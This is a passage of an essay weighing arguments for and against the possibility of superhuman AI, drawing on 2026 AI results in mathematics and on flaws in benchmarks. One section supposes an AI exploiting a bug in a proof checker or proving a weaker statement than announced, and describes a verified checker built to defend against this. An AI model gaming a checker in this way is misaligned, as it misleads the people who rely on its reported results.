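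Kelly also argues from engineering trade-offs that a device that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialised device, just as no one machine beats an average person at every physical task. This may be true, but people are general-purpose too, and superhuman AI only has to beat people. An AI can also consist of many specialised systems, and Kelly accepts that machines as a class already surpass an individual's physical abilities. Bundy notes that a program that merely passed each task to the right specialist wouldn't combine abilities as people do. This is a good reason to expect such a program to fail at some tasks, but it doesn't show that no system could combine abilities that way.

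The psychologist Steven Pinker objected to the concept of superintelligence in a 2022 debate with Aaronson. He defined intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment, and concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. A strategy that is clever under professional basketball rules may be stupid under college rules. Pinker therefore expected better and better gadgets, but no superintelligence.

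Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence and offered the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times as fast. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. He then added thousands of similar copies each of Einstein, John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, and thought that most people would call these AIs superintelligent. If the mind is a computation, they are possible in principle, and whether anyone can build them is an engineering question.

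Pinker replied that Einstein was not a genius outside his own field. Einstein recommended a world government as the only way to save humanity, and hearing this advice in seconds wouldn't make it wiser. That is fair, but it only shows that one fast genius would not be good at everything, which is why Aaronson's example includes many fast geniuses.

Pinker also argued that speed is little use in science because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, much as the number of possible solutions does in 3-SAT. Aaronson called this a "switcheroo" because the simulated Einstein has all of Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts as well as the extra speed, so he doesn't search blindly.

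In a second exchange, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can define and would recognise but which correspond to nothing in nature. He also denied that intelligence test scores could be extrapolated beyond people. He argued that programs in the 1970s could already recall strings of digits far better than any person, but that this ability did not help to cure cancer.

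He is right about the tests, but comparing people and machines task by task doesn't rely on them. Aaronson answered the comparison with Superman by distinguishing the claim that an idea is incoherent from the claim that it is physically impossible. A perpetual motion machine is a coherent idea, because we would know one if we saw it, but physics rules it out. If superintelligence is coherent in the same way, Pinker needs a reason to think it is physically impossible. The comparison with Superman is a poor one, because people have built machines that fly, see with X-rays and lift enormous weights, and it hardly matters that no single machine does all three.

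### Whether people can already understand everything

Deutsch accepts that machines could be as intelligent as people, but denies that they could be fundamentally more so. In his view, all thinking is computation, and any computer with a universal set of basic operations can run every program that another can. He concludes that human brains can think anything an AGI can, except where they lack speed or memory, and that technology can equalise those.

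In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Patel, Deutsch disputed the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that some ideas may be as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. He argued that if understanding such an idea required special hardware, that hardware could only be another computer, so engineers could connect an equivalent device to a human brain.

*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) objects that this confuses what a system could do in theory with how well it performs. All ordinary computers are universal, but some are more capable than others. Kelly likewise points out that universal computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited memory and time. A person working with pencil and paper at one step a second would need about 32 years to do what a computer running at a billion steps a second does in one second. She could also do it without understanding the result,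 just as a child can do long division without knowing why the rules work.

Deutsch answers that people could add the faster hardware to their own brains. Perhaps they could, but that would mean greater intelligence than the present human brain's is possible. These people would keep up with the machines by using the same technology, and Genewein and colleagues exclude that kind of help from the comparison.

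In a national survey, between 21% and 24% of American adults were at the lowest level of literacy, where people can't add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked Deutsch whether these people could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that if so many people have this difficulty, the cause must be their software, meaning what they have learned and wanted to learn, and not their hardware. He compared them to someone who would like to speak Mandarin but never wants it enough to do the work. Patel then cited identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that an unmeasured cause might explain this, such as parents unconsciously responding to a trait that the twins share.

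Patel probably has the stronger argument here, because an unidentified cause that operates in so many different families is a weak alternative to genes. But the case for intelligence above the human level doesn't depend on who is right. If software makes the difference between someone who can't add up a deposit slip and someone who can invent quantum computing, then better software might put a machine far ahead of both. Deutsch even guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody could rewire it neuron by neuron, so on his view a brain can be suitable for human thought and still never do any physics.

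### Diminishing returns in an unpredictable world

Greater intelligence might be possible but of little use. According to Sotala, two sceptics, Anderson and Lawrence, argue that the world is so complex that predicting further ahead requires exponentially more computing power and measurements, so beyond some point extra intelligence achieves very little.

Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and that halving the initial error takes four times as many measurements. Forecasting ten days further ahead would then require an initial error 32 times smaller, and so 1,024 times as many measurements, even for a superintelligence.

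Sotala agrees that such limits exist but sees no reason to think that people are near them. His main evidence is the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest with questions such as whether Greece would leave the European Union. The organisers used a Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and 0.5 is what someone gets by always saying 50%. If a forecaster gives a probability p to whatever actually happens, the score for that question is

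2(1 − p)².

At the end of the first year the best forecasters scored 0.25 and the others 0.37, where lower is better. By the end of the second year the best forecasters scored 0.07. Someone who always gave the correct answer a probability of 65% would score 0.25, while 57% would give 0.37 and 81% would give 0.07. The questions changed from year to year, so some of the improvement may not reflect greater skill. But the best forecasters also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. Some of them spent only a few hours a day on forecasting, so they can't have considered exponentially more possibilities.

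Sotala thinks AI could extend these gains. When people imagine how a situation will develop, they usually handle about three causes and six steps, perhaps because of limited working memory, whereas computer models can include thousands of variables. In his example, a professor predicted the course of Poland's economy after communism fairly well from just three factors: inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Less expert people named only two factors and produced no real forecast. The professor's one important mistake was to expect the government to close unproductive factories more ruthlessly than it did, and a larger model could have included the government's willingness to close them as a fourth factor. This is a single anecdote, and adding variables can make a model worse if there is too little data to estimate their effects.

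A second possible gain is in pattern recognition. Whether something is predictable depends partly on who is trying to predict it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed a good theory. Software has used people's "likes" on Facebook to describe their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends could. Some events may remain unpredictable. The best forecasters showed no ability to foresee attacks like those of September 11, 2001, though they could predict some of what governments would do afterwards. For political events three to five years away, human accuracy falls towards chance, and nobody knows how much better a more capable forecaster could do.

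Sotala also looks for diminishing returns among people. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented young Americans for decades. The table shows how many obtained a patent or a doctorate.

| Group | Patent | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 1% | 1% |
| Lowest quarter of the top 1% in ability | 3.8% | 20% |
| Highest quarter of the top 1% | 7.5% | 32% |
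| Top 1 in 10,000 | 19% | Not given |

Greater ability evidently keeps bringing benefits up to the top of the human range. But patents and university places are partly prizes in a competition. A runner who is 1% faster may win every race, so a small difference in ability can make a large difference in success. The figures also can't show what happens beyond the most able people.

Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone produces progress "thinkism". He argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading the existing literature, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. Cells grow at their own pace, he says, and a simulation can run faster than reality only by leaving something out. Pinker made the same objection to the idea of a sped-up Einstein, and Aaronson had already conceded that such an Einstein would experience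 a very long wait for each experimental result.

Having to wait for experiments limits how fast science can go, much as Thorstad's bottlenecks limit an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't put the limit at the human level. People have to wait too, and a better scientist can choose better experiments and learn more from each one. Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses by studying observations that Tycho Brahe had made. Sotala notes that chess players improve more by studying published games than by playing, and that AlphaGo learned from game records and from playing against itself. He concedes that an AI can't learn about people from its own simulations alone, because it needs outside data to check them, but the internet contains a great deal of such data. Mathematics needs no laboratory, and AI has recently made some of its most striking advances there.

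### Which side owes an argument

Kelly observes that no physical quantity is infinite as far as science knows, and asks what evidence we have that the limit of intelligence "is not us". Russell lists the point about infinity among arguments that hardly merit refutation. The simple answer is that a finite limit can be very far away. Nothing travels faster than light, for example, but light is about ten million times as fast as a cheetah.

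Sotala answers Kelly's question by arguing that it would be a strange coincidence if humans were at the limit of intelligence. The width of the birth canal and the brain's energy supply helped determine how intelligent humans are. The point at which more intelligence stops helping depends on the structure of the problems being solved, so there is no obvious reason why human intelligence should be at that point.

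People plainly differ in how good they are at mathematics and music, which suggests that selection has not pushed human intelligence to a physical limit. Biology does sometimes reach such a limit. A light-sensitive cell in the human eye can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. If selection had done the same with intelligence, it would be no coincidence to find humans at the limit, but people should then all be about equally good at these things.

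The level of the best human also depends on how many humans there are. If an ability follows a bell curve, the best of eight million people will typically be a little over five standard deviations above the average, and the best of eight billion a little over six. A law of nature that stopped machines at exactly the level of the best person would have to depend on the size of the human population.

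Someone who thinks that people are at the limit in every important task needs to argue for it. Russell asks what evidence there could even be that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the brain. It would be good evidence of a ceiling if, on one task after another, machines of very different designs kept improving until they equalled the best people and then all stopped. In chess and Go, machines passed the best human players without levelling off.

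Those who claim that superhuman AI is possible also have to argue for their position. AI Impacts supports its premise partly by saying that it knows of no reason to expect human brains to be near the limit of intelligence. This is an argument from ignorance, so its strength depends on how thoroughly such reasons have been looked for.

Mathematicians can prove the limit of skill in noughts and crosses, but nobody has a theory that would reveal such a limit in persuasion or political judgment, so the failure to find one there is weak evidence that none exists. Machines' success at Go supports the claim that they can clearly surpass people at some tasks, but the claim that a machine could persuade any government to do anything needs evidence about persuasion.

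## What the performance of existing systems proves

A working system can settle a question that arguments about brains and evolution leave open, but it proves only that machines can do what it does. For example, a machine that proves a famous theorem shows that machines can do so, but superhuman AI requires much more.

### Results in mathematics

The best-known recent result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number s above 1 is the sum

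ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to all complex numbers except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½. If this is true, it limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. For example, the standard formula estimates that there are about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes below 10²⁰, and under the hypothesis this estimate is off by less than 20 billion.

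In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of the company's AI model Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a related result, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). The proportion of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros proven to satisfy the hypothesis rose from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. In October OpenAI announced an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, under which the real parts of all the zeros stay below some fixed number less than 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked the proof. The mathematician Tim Santens, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had considered such a result "complete science fiction".

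On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he chose the approach, which combined two ideas that already worked in a much simpler setting, and steered Claude to the corresponding situation for the Riemann hypothesis. He writes that Claude then produced dozens of steps that astonished him and "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends less than six weeks later.

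This proves that an expert and an AI together can do what mathematicians had failed to do for 167 years, but not that Claude could have done it alone. In 1976 two mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any flat map. Nobody called that computer a superhuman mathematician, because it only checked a long list of cases they had given it. Claude contributed ideas as well as labour, so its share of the credit is much larger, but nobody can measure that share without seeing what Claude would have done with a less able partner.

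OpenAI's October proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory also followed earlier human work. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. OpenAI's model proved that it does when matter is left out. As DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) points out, this is only half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

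Douglas, Gross and colleagues, a committee of five experts, checked the result in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026). OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. An earlier statement by Douglas and colleagues calls the proof an "LLM produced result" (LLM means large language model) but doesn't describe how people guided the model.

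Other results are better evidence that AI can work with little guidance. An internal Claude model, with no human input, found the central algorithm in one refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), nearly every one of the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October came from a single AI agent given a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. However, people chose the problems, and outsiders can't check whether most of the prompts contained useful hints, because OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs.

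The AI fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems in total, so the AI fully solved about 6% of them. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls AI superhuman at solving open problems. By djbinder's count, 32 of the 100 open problems that papers mention most often were solved in six months during this wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for one year was four. Counterexamples made up only about a fifth of the AI results in djbinder's larger sample and 21% of OpenAI's batch, so AI can do more than find exceptions to conjectures.

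A list of open problems favours AI in one respect, because it leaves out the problems people have already solved. A fairer comparison would include problems that mathematicians had recently solved but not published, and the AI might fail to solve some of those. But a machine can be shown to clearly surpass the best people at something if it solves problems that they tried hard to solve and could not.

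### Contaminated benchmarks

Most evidence of AI's abilities outside mathematics comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Landgrebe and Smith argue that high benchmark scores are poor evidence of general intelligence, for two reasons. The questions and answers may have been in the training data (contamination). Developers also have reasons to optimise for the score, and a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure (Goodhart's law).

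SWE-bench tests AI systems on 2,294 real problems from public software projects. A solution counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests. The best systems scored nearly 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked, but in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model couldn't solve consistently and found serious flaws in 82 of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. A newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, uses code that isn't public. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

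Memorized answers make a model's score too high, but some of the faulty tests made scores too low by rejecting correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith also acknowledge that SWE-bench Pro has longer and harder tasks, so contamination explains only part of the gap between 23% and 70%.

There is also evidence from other benchmarks that scores can overstate a model's ability. In one experiment, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions and asked models to guess what it was. Some commercial models succeeded, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions, since knowing the subject isn't enough to work out which wrong answers an examiner chose. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. This can raise a score even if no version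 is better than the others. If chance variation in each score has a standard deviation of about 10 points, the best score among 20 equally good versions will be about 19 points too high on average.

A high score on a contaminated benchmark is weak evidence for or against an ability. Suppose a model with the ability has a 90% chance of a high score, and a model without it has a 30% chance. A high score then triples the odds that the model has the ability. If memorised answers would give a model without the ability an 85% chance of the same score, the odds rise by only 6%. Discovering the contamination should therefore lower our estimate of the odds almost to what it was before the test, but no lower.

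Landgrebe and Smith agree that bad benchmarks do not prove their impossibility thesis, because the thesis covers every possible machine, while each benchmark failure concerns only one measuring instrument. The case for impossibility still rests on their argument about complex systems.

### Problems with no answer to copy

A model can't memorise the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, so contamination can't explain AI's proofs of open problems as it might explain a score on SWE-bench. An unpublished human proof could still leak. Before OpenAI announced in September that its model had solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, rumours circulated about the proof's origins. OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. But secret human proofs of hundreds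 of open problems are not a plausible explanation for the October results.

AI does reuse published methods. Roman Sauer, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, has a favourite trick, which is to replace one kind of geometric space with another from a different branch of mathematics. He found the trick, along with two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The papers may well have been in the training data, but they didn't contain the solutions. Human mathematicians also learn methods from papers and apply them to new problems, and Sauer describes his own work this way.

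A developer could also cheat on a proof, for example by proving an easier statement than the one announced. This is why the committee's stronger tests mattered for Yang–Mills theory. When Leech and colleagues wrote, 42% of the October results came with a complete proof that the program Lean could check, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

An AI could also exploit a bug in the software that checks proofs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says people began to worry about this in 2026, when AI was finding such bugs and writing ever longer proofs. He hasn't seen an AI try it unless someone asked it to. But he wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false proof.

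His checker was ready in time for the Riemann hypothesis. The proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, and its Lean version has 17 million lines. Someone reading a line a second without a break would need more than six months. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it in about a day, after volunteers had established four things:

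- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's public library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly that statement.
- Several checkers accepted the proof, including con-leche and others that different people had written in different programming languages.

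No benchmark score has had this kind of scrutiny.

In October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith predicted that well-designed tests would show that machines can't cope with sequences of text that are absent from their training material. Six weeks later, Claude had helped to write 17 million lines of proof that weren't in any training material. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the proof consists of familiar small steps, but that is also true of every proof written by a person.

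Skeptics can reply more convincingly that mathematics, unlike conversation or politics, has fixed rules. Machines' success in mathematics refutes the claim that they can't handle anything new, but it doesn't show how well they handle a world whose rules keep changing.

### High scores and simple mistakes

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) was meant to be one of the hardest tests of academic knowledge and reasoning. Its questions come from many disciplines, and the best AI in the original paper answered 8% correctly. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with the help of tools. The 8% was low partly because the organisers kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong. Since most of the questions are public, contamination may also explain some of the rise.

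Superhuman AI has to match the best person at each task. By that standard, a score of 74.2% on the exam is still below the human level, because at least one expert could answer each question, namely the person who wrote it. This holds even though probably no single person could score that high across so many specialised subjects. The exam also has only questions with known answers, whereas much expert work is deciding what to ask.

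*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Google researchers, has 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and slightly different versions of each question. The researchers argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. Problems with visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with those than with text.

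Random mistakes could explain the fall to 86%, since a model that is right 97% of the time has a 0.97⁵, or 86%, chance of being right five times in a row. But if a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, the same model will succeed only about 5% of the time, unless it detects and corrects its mistakes. A model can revise a mathematical proof until it passes a checker such as Lean, but few other kinds of work have a checker as good.

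The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, just as a list of open problems contains only what people have failed to solve. The exam therefore makes AI look weaker relative to people than it is, while the list makes it look stronger. Together they still show that an AI can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis and be unreliable at things a child finds easy, which is very rare in people.

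### From one field to all of them

A person who wins prizes in mathematics can almost certainly also read a clock, follow a conversation and plan a holiday. We can infer general ability from exceptional ability in people because human abilities tend to be correlated. Models like Claude are much broader than a Go program, so their abilities may also be correlated to some extent, but the errors in Humanity's First Exam are a reason not to assume that they are correlated in the same way as people's.

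Mathematics may also be a special case because proofs are easy to check. A developer can let a model attempt millions of proofs, reward those that pass and repeat the process without a person judging any of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". If he is right, we should expect similar results in programming, chip design and other work where a computer can score the attempts. His argument gives less reason to expect them in diplomacy or literary criticism, where experts disagree about what a good result is, or in founding a company, where the result takes years to appear.

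Probably the most important open question about existing systems is whether their success will spread to work that no computer can score. Models can already do many things of this kind, such as holding a conversation, which is some evidence that it will. A sceptic can answer that models learned these things by imitating people, and that imitation may not be enough to equal the best people.

### Measuring ability above the human level

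Even if AI matched or surpassed people in such work, we might find it hard to tell. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, uses "superhuman" for systems far better than the best people, though superhuman AI need not be that much better at any one task. He compares the problem to testing chess programs. In 1970 grandmasters could have judged a program's strength well by grading its moves. This would have stopped working by the late 1990s, because programs had begun to find winning moves that grandmasters would have marked as mistakes. Today people rank chess programs by having them play each other.

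In most work, people and machines can't compete head to head as they do in chess. If a person and a machine both get full marks on an exam, the exam can't show which is better or by how much. Tests that use human judgments as the right answers can even make a better machine look worse. Suppose doctors find 50 cancers in 1,000 scans, and an AI finds the same 50 and ten more that no doctor can see. A test that treats the doctors' findings as correct would count those ten as false alarms. Following the patients for a year could show that the AI was right, but Manheim doubts that anyone would bother. Treatment recommendations are even harder to test, because doctors would reject one that looked wrong to them and never learn how it would have worked.

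Manheim's example of self-driving cars shows that a test can also fail to measure how large an advantage is. He says these cars already have fewer accidents than human drivers. But they have to obey the speed limit, so nobody knows whether they would still be safer if they drove much faster.

This problem affects claims of a large lead more than claims of equality. To check whether an AI at least matches the best doctors, researchers can compare what happens to their patients, without knowing the ideal treatment for any of them. Such comparisons are slow and expensive, which is one reason there is much more evidence about mathematics than about medicine or management. The lack of a demonstration in those fields is therefore only weak evidence that machines can't surpass people there.

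### Moving goalposts

People move the goalposts when they change what counts as success after seeing the result. Sceptics are usually the ones accused of this, since many once said that some achievement would require real intelligence, then lost interest in it when a machine succeeded. But changing one's mind about a test can be reasonable. Many people thought only a generally intelligent machine could play chess well, and chess programs showed they were wrong about chess.

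In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) responds to the objection that OpenAI's October results have no practical use. He concedes that he knows of no direct application. One result is a faster method for a calculation called the Fourier transform, and he doesn't expect anyone to adopt it soon. But he thinks these critics misunderstand how mathematics eventually contributes to science and technology. Practical use is also irrelevant to whether AI can surpass mathematicians, because nobody judges a mathematician's ability by whether a theorem is useful within a week. Aaronson also discusses the Association for Human Mathematics, which complained that mathematicians hadn't asked for this work. That complaint is about OpenAI's conduct and gives no reason to doubt its AI's ability.

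The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss afterwards, because people had named the problem in advance. Yudkowsky says that for three decades it was the mathematical result most often cited as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He admits that someone could reasonably have asked whether earlier successes were famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. Forecasters also did not expect the proof so soon. According to Mowshowitz, a public forecast put it in 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July, although some participants had probably not updated their predictions.

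But the test was about whether AI was dangerous, not whether it matched people at everything. Anyone who now cites the proof as showing that AI has reached human level at everything is changing the standard too, this time to make it easier to meet. Enthusiasts also lower the standard when they count a special case as a solved problem, or credit an AI alone with what it did alongside an expert. Claude's failure at the Riemann hypothesis in August led few enthusiasts to doubt that AI would eventually succeed, so sceptics may ask why its success in November should count for so much.

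An AI success can consistently count as much stronger evidence than a failure would have, if people considered success unlikely beforehand. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that superhuman AI is impossible. She gives AI a 10% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 if superhuman AI is possible, and a 5% chance if it isn't. A proof would lower her 20% to about 11%, whereas a year without one would raise it only to about 21%. This difference is justified as long as she chose her figures before she knew the result.

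### Which claims the evidence supports

In the table, "proved" means at least one system has done what the claim describes, "supported" means there is good evidence but no example, and "open" means existing systems don't settle the matter.

| Claim | Status | Main evidence or gap |
|---|---|---|
| A machine can surpass the best people at one game | Proved | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol |
| An expert working with AI can solve problems that defeated everyone before | Proved | The Riemann hypothesis |
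| AI can solve some such problems with very little human guidance | Proved | The Exponential Time Hypothesis; most of OpenAI's 372 results |
| AI can be superhuman in one hard field, at solving open problems in mathematics | Proved | 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems settled in six months |
| AI can be superhuman in all of mathematics, including choosing problems and building theories | Supported | Claude's ideas in the Riemann proof, though Alpöge chose the approach |
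| AI can be superhuman in most fields where a computer can check the work | Supported | The same training methods should apply |
| AI can match the best experts on exam questions in every academic field | Supported | 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, up from 8% |
| AI can be as reliable as people at simple tasks | Open | 86% on Humanity's First Exam when models had to be consistent |
| AI can match the best people where nobody can easily check the work | Open | Few good measurements |
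| AI can be superhuman in all fields | Open | No system has matched people at virtually all intellectual tasks |
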